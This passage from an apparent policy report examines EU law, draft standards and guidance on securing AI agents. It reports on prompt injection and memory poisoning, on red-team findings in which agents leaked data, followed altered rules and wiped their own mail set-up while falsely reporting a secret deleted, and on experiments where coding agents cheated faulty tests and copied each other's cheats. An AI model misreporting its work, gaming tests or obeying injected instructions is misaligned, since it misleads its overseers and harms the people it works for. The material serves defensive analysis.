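Article 15 does not mention read-only logins or fixed templates. Such details belong in standards, three of which deal with the security of AI. The Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act. Their security standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), is a draft, as the "pr" indicates. ETSI, the third European organisation, has published a separate standard, EN 304 223. The international bodies ISO and IEC are working on ISO/IEC 27090.

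| | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Threats specific to AI, in high-risk systems; others may use it | AI systems that use deep neural networks, from design to end of life | Security threats to AI systems |
| Legal force | Voluntary; presumption of conformity with Article 15(5) if the Commission cites it | Voluntary; no presumption under the AI Act | Voluntary guidance; no presumption |
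| Latest known status | Draft; publication forecast for January 2027 | Published | Final draft in April 2026 |
| Relevance to agents | Defines indirect prompt injection; no heading on agents | Names indirect prompt injection | Source for the definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 |

EN 304 223 applies most widely of the three. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, it sets out thirteen principles for organisations that sell, integrate or operate AI. The distributor is one of them, and the standard could apply to its invoice agents as well as the recruitment agent. But no law makes the distributor follow the standard, and following it doesn't prove compliance with Article 15.

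prEN 18282 matters most for providers of high-risk agents. Its May 2026 draft covers agents better than the Act's list of attacks does. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as instructions that an attacker embeds in data, such as documents or web content, that an AI system later processes, which clearly includes a hidden instruction in a CV.

The draft's definition of data poisoning is also wider than the Act's, because it includes poisoning of data that a system uses "during inference or retrieval processes", while it is running. A false note in an agent's memory is such data, so the definition plausibly covers memory poisoning. The draft isn't fully consistent, because its statement of scope repeats the Act's narrower wording about training data.

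The table of contents, however, suggests little coverage of agents. Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them, about eleven pages in total. Threats to generative AI, which includes the language models that agents use, have a single clause of about a page, without these subdivisions. No heading mentions agents, tools or permissions.

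The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and networks, because other standards deal with it. This is reasonable in principle, but the best defence against the confused deputy, a read-only login, could be classed as either conventional or AI-specific security. It is one of the oldest security measures, and in the email agent it defends against an attack that exists only because of the language model. A provider that treats the login as conventional security can follow prEN 18282 without making the login read-only. The email example that Nannini and colleagues report suggests that the drafters didn't intend this.

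Nannini and colleagues argue more generally for the same conclusion. They reason that any standard implementing Article 15 for systems that use tools must deal with permissions in the system's architecture. They acknowledge that such statements are their own inferences from the Act, because the drafts they worked from in January 2026 were confidential and could still change. Their reasoning is sound as a description of what a good standard would contain, but the published version may not include it. The draft also lets providers replace measures that are "not reasonably attainable" with alternatives they can justify.

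### From draft to presumption of conformity

The public enquiry on prEN 18282, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, began on 7 May 2026. The German standards body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July. In the summer, CEN-CENELEC forecast publication for 12 January 2027. In September, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed the standard as under development.

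Comments from the enquiry may come too late for the first edition. To speed up the AI standards, the two organisations decided that some delayed drafts could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on those drafts will be addressed in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a comment made in June that it covers agents' permissions in too little detail would not be addressed until a second edition.

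According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

One AI Act standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

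If the security standard appears in January and the Commission takes the same three months to cite it, providers could rely on it from about April 2027, almost eight months before the duty starts for recruitment agents. That is enough time to adjust a login, but perhaps not to redesign a product. Until the security standard is cited, a provider can show that it has a procedure for making its agent secure, but no cited standard will describe what a secure agent is.

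### How many attacks should an agent survive?

Resilience has to be measured, and the draft standard prEN 18282 has a chapter on testing. Its headings include adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing (in which specialists play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is good enough. With agents, an acceptance criterion can look strict and still allow a successful attack.

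Suppose a provider tests its email agent with hidden instructions and finds that the model follows 1% of them. If each malicious email succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63% for 100 emails and over 99% for 500. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a fraudster who keeps trying will probably succeed.

Even if a provider tries 300 hidden instructions and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be almost 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row.

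These figures also overstate the agent's security, because attackers don't choose their sentences at random. Someone who can buy the same agent can test attack sentences on it first and send only one that works. An agent that resists 300 standard phrases from a published list may therefore fail against the first sentence tailored to it, so a tester's assumptions about the attacker's knowledge matter a great deal.

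As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the workable reading of "resilient" is that the whole system limits the harm when the model follows a hidden instruction, not that the model never follows one. Article 15's wording supports this reading because it covers the AI system, not just the model, and lists "control" of attacks alongside prevention and detection. The May draft of prEN 18282 defines a control as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack, including by reducing its propagation.

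On this reading, a provider would report how often the model follows hidden instructions and what the agent can do when that happens. For the read-only email agent, the second result is a short list that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. A provider that measures only the first could spend a great deal of money reducing the rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the fraudster could offset that by sending about twice as many emails.

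### Are general rules enough for agents?

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as Nannini and colleagues report. In October 2025, a policy committee of the computing association ACM raised similar concerns about whether existing oversight was adequate for agents.

The Act's broad definitions are one argument for the existing approach. According to Nannini and colleagues, the legislature deliberately chose technology-neutral terms so that it wouldn't have to keep updating them. A 2024 definition of "agent" could easily have excluded many of today's products. They also say that the bodies writing the standards have publicly recognised that agents need particular attention.

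This argument is convincing about scope but not about controls. Because the terms are broad, an agent counts as an AI system and a hidden instruction counts as an attack. But they don't specify whether a provider should use a read-only login or whether an inspector should insist on one. Those decisions require technical detail, which has to come from other sources and goes out of date faster. Nannini and colleagues themselves note that the main recent surveys and classifications of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting of prEN 18282.

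The May draft suggests that The Future Society was partly right. The standard will address some of the problem, since it defines the most important new attack and may use an email agent as an example. But with only about one page on generative AI, it is unlikely to "fully address" the problem.

*Security, privacy, and agentic AI in a regulatory view* (Zhang and Maharjan, 2026) reviewed 24 EU documents on AI from 2024 and 2025 and also found little that is specific to agents. The first formal mention of agentic AI came in October 2025. Most of the documents discussed security only in general terms, and rules for specific kinds of AI were sparse. The selection probably exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out the draft standards and includes several texts on supercomputers, equality and human rights, where rules on agents' permissions would be out of place.

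Official guidance could supply the missing detail more quickly than a standard. Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the AI Office had published none specifically on agents. Since then, agents have appeared in guidance on other subjects:

- **Transparency.** In July 2026 the Commission published final guidelines on when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) mentions AI agents in its announcement, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that the guidelines contain specific wording on them.
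- **Classification.** Draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk also cover complex or interconnected AI systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. They can help a provider find out whether Article 15 applies, but not how to comply with it.

As of December 2026, the AI Office appears to have issued no guidance on securing agents. On its page about agents, the Commission still calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary" and mentions one relevant project, a call for tenders that includes work on how to evaluate the safety and security of agents. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which would cover the security duty. The guidelines could explain, for example, that an agent's login should permit only what its task requires, and that telling the agent to stay within those limits is no substitute for restricting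 its access. The guidelines would not be binding, but the security duty would still be, at least for high-risk agents.

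## Groups of agents: what incidents and experiments show

Assessments under the AI Act cover an AI system, those under the Cyber Resilience Act cover a product, and those under NIS2 cover the risks of a single organisation. Agents increasingly work in groups. ENISA's 2023 framework described such groups in one paragraph, which gave no security advice. Much of the relevant evidence dates from 2026 and consists of a data leak at a social network, a two-week attempt to break six agents, and a series of controlled experiments.

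### Moltbook's database and its users

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, and people could watch. It had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code.

At the end of January, security researchers browsing the site as ordinary visitors took only minutes to find a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, such a key is harmless if the database checks which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had not set up that check. Anyone on the internet could therefore read 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed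 credentials for another company.

Outsiders could also change posts, which is especially dangerous on a site for agents because someone could have hidden an instruction in a popular post and thousands of agents might have read it. Moltbook's early fixes blocked only reading, and Wiz then edited a post to show that outsiders could still make changes. Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz contacted it.

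Ordinary security guidance covers this failure well. The remedy was access control, and an inspector could have found the fault by requesting a record from the database without logging in. The Commission's NIS2 regulation requires access control and applies to social networks, although Moltbook was probably too small to be covered.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A few people may have owned most of them, because Moltbook set no limit on registrations and a short program could create millions of accounts. The site also did not check whether an "agent" was AI. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

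Csernatoni and Pawlak distinguish the leak, a technical failure, from a governance problem, which is that it becomes harder to trace who did what when a few people act through many machines. Suppose a Moltbook account posted a fraudulent investment tip. The agent might have written it unprompted, its owner might have dictated it, or a stranger might have posted it with the agent's stolen token or edited the post directly in the database. Securing the database and replacing the tokens would rule out both kinds of tampering in future, but would not help show whether the agent or its owner was behind a post.

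Ordinary social networks have long had a similar problem with fake accounts, and limiting registrations and verifying owners would have helped Moltbook too. But to find out whether an agent or its owner chose the words of a post, an investigator needs a record of the instructions the agent received. Whoever runs the agent, not Moltbook, would hold that record, and security rules for a website's own database would not make it available.

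### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* tested how agents respond when someone deliberately misleads them, a question on which the Moltbook leak provides little evidence. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Four used the language model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

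The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, many of which required only conversation. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the full message.

In another case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no delete function, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox at the provider, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. The agent did the damage through its general ability to run commands, so stricter permissions would have prevented it.

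In the case that matters most for groups, a researcher persuaded an agent to keep a link to a shared document of rules in its memory, then changed the rules. The agent followed the new version. It tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also sent the link to another agent and explained the rules without being asked.

Nannini and colleagues describe this as a compromised agent that "taught others to bypass safety policies". That goes further than the case, which describes the agent passing on the link but no other agent acting on the rules. The case does show how a hostile instruction could spread. A familiar access rule would block this by letting only the owner change text that an agent treats as instructions.

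Useful knowledge spread through the same channels. One agent taught another how to download research papers. An agent refused a researcher's request to move a file and warned its neighbour, which had complied, that the request looked like manipulation. The neighbour then said it would stop complying with such requests. Cutting off all communication between agents would therefore remove a source of protection as well as a source of risk.

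Agreement between agents can also give false confidence. A researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them, claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, and each treated the other's refusal as confirmation. But they had verified the owner's identity by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, so they would also have trusted an impostor who really controlled the account.

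These cases prove that such failures can happen, which was the project's aim, but they don't show how often. The agents had much more access than a careful company would give them, people started most of the agents' actions, and the researchers did not document every failed attack. Some attacks failed repeatedly. For example, an agent refused to publish a message designed to spread from one agent to the next, even after the researcher disguised the instructions.

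### How cheating spreads among coding agents

Measuring how much one agent's behaviour affects another's requires a controlled experiment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with six commercial models, each with its design and predictions registered in advance. The total of 20,111 agents is the number of sessions in which a model submitted work, so an agent that worked for three rounds is counted three times. About 80% of the sessions used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

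Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test and told them to explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

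When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, and an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Rejecting cheats reduces copying, but agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

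The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the rest.

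The gap between 44% and 2% probably exaggerates the neighbours' influence. Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. Neighbours worked on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce clusters of cheating even if agents didn't copy each other. The experiments with different labels are stronger evidence because only the label changed.

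The effect also faded in some conditions. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, when agents that had seen an accepted cheat continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session may therefore limit the spread of a bad practice, at least if the old record does not come with it.

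Models differed a great deal. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't make Claude Opus 5.5 a safe choice for every group.

The experiments involved only programming work, with no intruder and no stolen data, and most of them started with a planted cheat, so they can't predict how often a company's agents will pay a fraudster. They do show that how an agent behaves on its own can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. This result is most relevant where agents build on a record of each other's accepted work, such as a shared code repository. It might also apply to the electricity distributor's invoice agents if they could read a log in which payments without a purchase order had gone through, but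 nobody has shown that.

The findings suggest a practical control, which is to run tests that the agents can't see before labelling any work as accepted. The order matters because, after a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents copied a cheat that was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. An auditor could easily check whether the hidden tests exist and when they run.

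### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Suppose a company tests its 20 agents separately and finds that each has a 10% chance of following a hostile message. If the agents respond independently, the chance that at least one follows the message is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. To bring that below 5%, the company would have to reduce each agent's rate to about 0.26%, or one message in 390.

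Agents that share a language model are unlikely to respond independently, since a message that misleads one will often mislead the others. In the extreme case where all 20 always respond alike, the chance that at least one follows the message is only 10%, but whenever one does, the other 19 do too.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose one hostile message in ten is unusually persuasive and misleads each agent 82% of the time, while each of the other nine does so 2% of the time. Each agent is still misled 10% of the time on average.

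| | Independent agents | Partly similar agents | Identical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent follows | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one follows | 88% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that ten or more follow | About 1 in 140,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Average number that follow | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When agents share a model, incidents are less frequent but much larger. A test of one agent can't reveal this because its result, shown in the top row, is the same in every column. An attacker who finds one message that works can also send it to all 20 agents.

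The same problem affects agents that check each other. If three agents each miss 10% of fraudulent invoices independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they use the same model and make the same mistakes, all three may miss the same one in ten. Using different models would help, unless the agents rely on the same flawed source, as the two agents did when they both trusted the Discord account.

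Communication makes the agents even less independent. At Vaid's 7% rate for lone agents, one or two of 20 would probably cheat. But if one accepted cheat appears in a record that the other 19 can read, his 94% figure suggests that about 18 of them will cheat. A company therefore has to test the group with its real messages and shared records. As with hidden instructions, the NIS2 regulation lets the company decide whether to run such a test.

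### Threats that exist only between agents

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe group.

For example, one personnel agent may tell employees the average salary of any team, and another may tell them who is on that team. Together, these answers are harmless for a team of 30 but reveal a person's salary if the team has only one member. Neither agent has malfunctioned or exceeded its permissions, and a tester who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong.

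Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, fleets of agents that overwhelm a target together, and attackers who divide a harmful task among agents so that each part looks innocent. They say they want to anticipate threats from groups of agents, including some not yet widely observed, so their list is partly a forecast, unlike the failures in *Agents of Chaos*.

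One reply is that network security already has tools for much of this. Segmentation divides a network so that each system can reach only the others it needs. Message authentication verifies which system sent a message, and rate limits cap how many requests a sender can make in a given period. The table shows how these and similar controls apply to groups of agents.

| Threat | Familiar control | What can still go wrong |
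|---|---|---|
| An impostor poses as another agent | Authenticated messages | The real agent sends a false message |
| A hostile instruction passes between agents | Segmentation; fixed forms instead of free text | A form contains a false bank account |
| One owner's agents flood a service | Rate limits for each owner | Many owners each stay below the limit |
| Harmless answers combine to reveal a secret | One access policy for both agents | Nobody foresaw that combination |
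| Agents hide messages in ordinary text | Short messages in a fixed format | Any remaining free text can carry signals |

The reply is convincing but incomplete. Rate limits alone would have made mass registration on Moltbook much harder. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves recommend least privilege, isolation for risky actions and checks on messages between agents. Nannini and colleagues, who adopt their argument, point to a proposal that applies mandatory access control to groups of agents. Mandatory access control is an established technique in which a central policy, not the individual program, sets what each program may do.

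So the disagreement is more about what to assess than about tools. A company can give every agent a login with limited access and still overlook that a stranger's email can reach the bank through two approvals. A list of what each agent can read and change therefore has to include what the agents can send each other. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, recommends that security standards for groups start with the governance of single agents. This order makes sense because authenticated messages are of little use if several agents share a password, but governing single agents is not enough.

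Familiar controls are weakest at tracing an action to the agent that took it. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments let agents use the existing account of a person or a service. If one agent delegates a task to another, which delegates it again, the logs may show only a shared account. The NIS2 regulation requires a unique identity for every system, which would help the companies it binds. But access systems are designed for fairly stable roles, and an agent may create a sub-agent that exists for less than a minute.

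To trace why an agent made a payment, the company would also need a reference that stays with the task from the employee's request through every message to the bank. Even a complete trail may not settle who is responsible. When the agent in *Agents of Chaos* wiped its email set-up, those who could be held responsible included the person who made the request, the owner who had not restricted access, and the developers of the agent software and the model.

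### Do the standards on impact and oversight cover groups?

Nannini and colleagues claim that two international standards lack a method for groups of agents. ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing how an AI system affects people. They argue that if a main agent delegates work to sub-agents, an assessment of the main agent may leave out people affected only by the sub-agents, and that the standard doesn't explain how to include them. In their view, ISO/IEC 42105, a draft on human oversight, assumes a single system that presents separate results to a human reviewer.

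The public parts of ISO/IEC 42005 are consistent with the claim. The contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) has no heading on groups of agents or on combining assessments, and the official scope refers to people affected by "an AI system and its foreseeable applications". These parts do not fully confirm the claim, because advice on sub-agents could appear in the sections on the complexity of the environment in which a system operates and on "other relevant interested parties".

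The evidence on ISO/IEC 42105 is thinner. ISO/IEC (2025) describes its scope as guidance on human control and monitoring of "AI systems", and neither mentions nor excludes groups of agents. The text may also have changed since Nannini and colleagues examined it, because the German enquiry on the ISO/IEC draft stayed open until 16 February 2026.

Even if the claim is correct, the gap has limited consequences for security. Both documents are guidance and give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42005 is more about effects on people than defence against attackers. A company that runs all its agents itself could also define them as one AI system and assess them together. This is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each company may know only what its own agents can do.

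## What EU bodies have proposed since 2025

Official advice could fill some of the gaps in EU laws and standards. In June 2025, Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, writing as members of ENISA's Advisory Group, asked the agency to provide such advice on AI in general. The group's opinions do not bind ENISA.

### What the Advisory Group wanted

The group asked for a practical guide to securing AI systems and an analysis comparing the guide with EU policy. It also wanted a worksheet for small companies, many of which have no process for managing security risks. The worksheet would list the minimum steps for adopting a system with an AI component.

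Some of the group's other requests would help outsiders check whether a control works, which is the third question of the coverage test. It wanted ENISA to publish minimum practices and controls for each type of AI system and organisation, with measurable ways to assess them. The group based this idea on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. It also asked for standard contract clauses on AI security and a process for reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems.

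The group imagined a regulator like the EU's aviation safety agency, with the power to order changes to an AI system already in use. Every AI system operating in the EU would then need a declared "responsible" owner, which would help with lost attribution. The NIS2 regulation only suggests recording an owner.

The group did not mention agents, but it named prompt injection among the weaknesses that need special attention and observed that organisations were starting to delegate decisions to AI. It therefore proposed that the Cyber Europe crisis exercise include a scenario in which an attacker manipulates an AI model into changing its decisions about energy, medicine or finance. It also wanted ENISA to treat AI that makes decisions differently from AI that only supports them. This distinction would separate an agent that pays invoices from one that recommends payment.

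Other requests suit agents less well. For recovery after an attack, the group listed restoring data, retraining the model and fixing vulnerabilities. But if a fraudster plants a false note in an invoice agent's memory, somebody has to find the note, and the model doesn't need retraining.

### France's route to a guide on agents

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published its first advice on generative AI, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, in April 2024. It covers systems built on language models and warns that they can endanger the other systems they connect to and the data they process. That warning is relevant to agents, but Campus Cyber's *Guide implémentation Sécurité IA*, a working group's manual for applying the recommendations, explicitly excludes agents.

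In February 2025, ANSSI published a risk analysis, *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques*, which concentrates on the security of AI systems themselves on the grounds that others had already written a lot about AI in attack and defence. According to Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*, Germany, Italy, Estonia and several countries outside the EU co-signed it. The advice includes mapping the supply chain and monitoring systems continuously.

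A separate guide, ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, deals with systems that retrieve outside information and add it to the model's input. The mail agent in the electricity distributor's office does something similar when it opens an invoice. The guide covers how these systems access, select and use outside sources, and reports that attackers already use some of the published attacks on their components.

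On 30 October 2026, ANSSI published a guide specifically about agents, *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*. It belongs to a series of short guides to key good practices, mainly for security managers, architects and other specialists. ANSSI may revise it as threats and technology change, which is easier than revising a standard. The French guide is not binding, and a German or Irish inspector does not have to treat it as a description of good practice. Still, it shows that an EU country's authority can publish guidance on securing agents without waiting for a European standard.

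Two other EU bodies have covered related subjects. The European Data Protection Board issued a training guide on secure AI systems that process personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board published guidelines on Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems*. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, advises other security teams on using generative AI and warns that it opens new routes for attackers.

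### ENISA's note on frontier AI

ENISA's July 2026 note on the "Frontier AI Era" addresses national authorities, policymakers, service providers and defenders. According to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026), the note came out on 7 July, the same day as the Commission's Action Plan.

Most of its 16 pages concern attackers who use AI. ENISA reports that attackers can weaponise a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure, and that the median time from breaking in to stealing data has fallen to 72 minutes. One unnamed company told the agency that it had about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. With frontier AI tools, it then had about 500 a day. These counts come from a single company and the timings from industry research, so the figures are better as examples of the trend than as measurements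 of it.

ENISA then describes eight structural challenges. Seven concern finding, reporting and fixing software flaws. The last is the "inside-out" attack, in which a compromised update or open-source component gets the attacker past the company's outer defences. This threat is familiar, and it also applies to agents.

The main passage on securing agents is part of one recommendation, in which ENISA tells defenders to protect "agentic endpoints and enterprise browsers". It calls these critical new attack surfaces because agents increasingly act on their own there. ENISA doesn't define an agentic endpoint, but presumably means a device, such as a laptop or server, on which an agent works. It recommends software that uses machine learning to detect and block attacks in real time on every machine.

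This would help with some failures. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* ran commands that wiped its own email set-up, and monitoring software might well flag that. The software is less likely to detect a fraudulent payment that looks like a legitimate one. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, as ChatGPT's Deep Research did in the ShadowLeak case, the customer cannot install the protection there.

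ENISA also gives no technical instructions for securing browsers with AI agents, which ETSI's draft standard leaves out.

The passage puts agents in scope but names no specific threat to them. An inspector could check whether protective software runs on every machine, but not whether it would recognise a misled agent. Elsewhere in the note, ENISA recommends "runtime AI guards" and asks developers to make models "structurally constrained (stronger than a guardrail)", but does not make clear what either term means. It also repeats the older and more useful advice to build in least privilege. The note does not mention indirect prompt injection or memory poisoning.

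### Faster patches and human review

Many companies have a change advisory board that must approve changes to important systems. ENISA argues that these boards are too slow to approve a fix in the few minutes available, and calls this the "Authority Gap". Providers of critical services may therefore have to let software install patches without human approval. In the same note, ENISA wants AI workflows in incident response to be "human-gated", and tells defenders to keep "human review firmly in the loop".

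These demands are partly compatible because they concern different tasks. ENISA links human review to the 24-hour deadline for notifying authorities, which leaves time for a person to read the draft. The demands conflict when defenders have to respond to an attack. ENISA wants them to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes on average, and few companies could have a person examine every alarm that quickly at night.

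For patches, ENISA proposes weighing the risk that an update breaks something against the risk of a breach. Suppose 2% of automatic updates break an office system, each causing €50,000 of damage, and a day of human testing would catch all of them. Patching immediately would then cost an average of €1,000 per update. If a breach would cost €2 million, patching immediately is better if the chance of a breach during the day of testing exceeds 0.05%.

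For the distributor's grid controls, a broken update might cost €5 million and a breach €20 million. The threshold is then 0.5%, ten times higher, so the same flaw could justify patching automatically in the office but waiting a day in the control room.

ENISA gives no thresholds, and it describes the AI-driven breach as a "near-certainty". That is doubtful for the average flaw, because attackers had exploited around 1% of published vulnerabilities, according to Mayoral-Vilches, though AI could raise that share. ENISA does mention a better source of numbers in its note, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which companies can use to decide which flaws to fix first.

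A company can satisfy both demands by having people set rules in advance. The rules could allow automatic patches on office laptops, require approval for changes to grid controls, and let software disconnect a suspicious machine immediately because reconnecting it is easy. An inspector could check those rules. ENISA's call for auditable frameworks for AI security tools would allow such rules, but ENISA doesn't propose them.

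ENISA also warns that updates may cause downtime and that AI-written patches may introduce new bugs, but its note overlooks the risk that somebody could mislead the AI system that chooses and installs patches. That system is itself an agent, and it can change almost every machine in the company. An attacker could, for example, hide an instruction in a vulnerability report that the agent reads. The hypothetical update agent in the Australian guide, which deleted firewall logs for an insider, had the same kind of access. One sensible limit would be to let the patching agent install only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature.

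### Nine commitments in the Action Plan

The European Commission's Action Plan sets out nine "key actions". The last column contains an assessment of what each could do for a company's own agents, such as the distributor's.

| Action | Owner | Date | Possible benefit for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including their cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 | Better-tested models |
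| 2. Blueprint for access to advanced AI cyber capabilities | Commission, with ENISA | Q4 2026 | Little |
| 3. Secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Q4 2026 | Tests of defensive agents |
| 4. Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI in security operations | ENISA, with other EU bodies | From Q3 2026 | Advice on defensive agents |
| 5. Vulnerability management fit for AI | Commission, member states, ENISA, industry | From Q3 2026 | Faster fixes to ordinary software |
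| 6. Pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA, with the Commission and others | Q4 2026 | Safer components |
| 7. Grand Challenge on AI that helps fix vulnerabilities | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre and ENISA | Q4 2026 | Faster fixes to ordinary software |
| 8. Computing power for testing and running defensive AI | Commission and member states | None given | Little |
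| 9. Training for security staff in using AI | Commission, member states, industry | Q4 2026 | Better-informed staff |

The dates make the plan hard to enforce. The five actions due in the fourth quarter have until 31 December 2026. Actions 4 and 5 have a start date but no end date, and action 8 has no date.

Action 4 matters most because it provides for guidance. Its first half concerns protection from attackers who use AI, which is also the main subject of ENISA's July note. Its second half concerns the secure use of AI in security operations, which could include an agent that reads the distributor's security logs but does not include the invoice agents.

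In the body of the plan, the Commission also expects ENISA to issue advice on securely using AI models and systems "for the broader ecosystem". This advice could cover the invoice agents and comes close to the guide that the Advisory Group requested. But it has no date, and the plan's list of actions includes only the narrower wording of action 4.

Companies will bring their own tools and model access to the testing platform and try out AI on tasks such as finding flaws and responding to incidents, in simulated networks where mistakes do no harm. Testers could also use the platform to check whether a hidden sentence in a log file misleads a defensive agent, though the Commission doesn't ask for such a test.

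The plan does not mention AI agents. It mentions prompt injection once, in a list of risks that companies must assess and mitigate "in line with relevant provisions of the AI Act". This reference adds little for agents, since the Act's security requirement for AI systems covers only high-risk ones. An electricity distributor's invoice agents, for example, are not high-risk under the Act. In a footnote, the Commission describes AI "used in critical infrastructure" as high-risk, but the Act's category is narrower.

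### ENISA's autumn reports and its own AI policy

ENISA has published two large assessments since July. Its Threat Landscape of September 2026 covers events in 2025 and describes AI as a tool for criminals, state-linked groups and people who spread disinformation. The chapters are arranged mainly by type of attacker, and none is about attacks on AI systems. ENISA attributes 51.3% of recorded activity to attacks that flood a service with traffic and 39.5% to unauthorised access. If a hidden instruction caused an agent to pay a fraudster, the case would probably be recorded as fraud, and the totals wouldn't show that an agent was involved.

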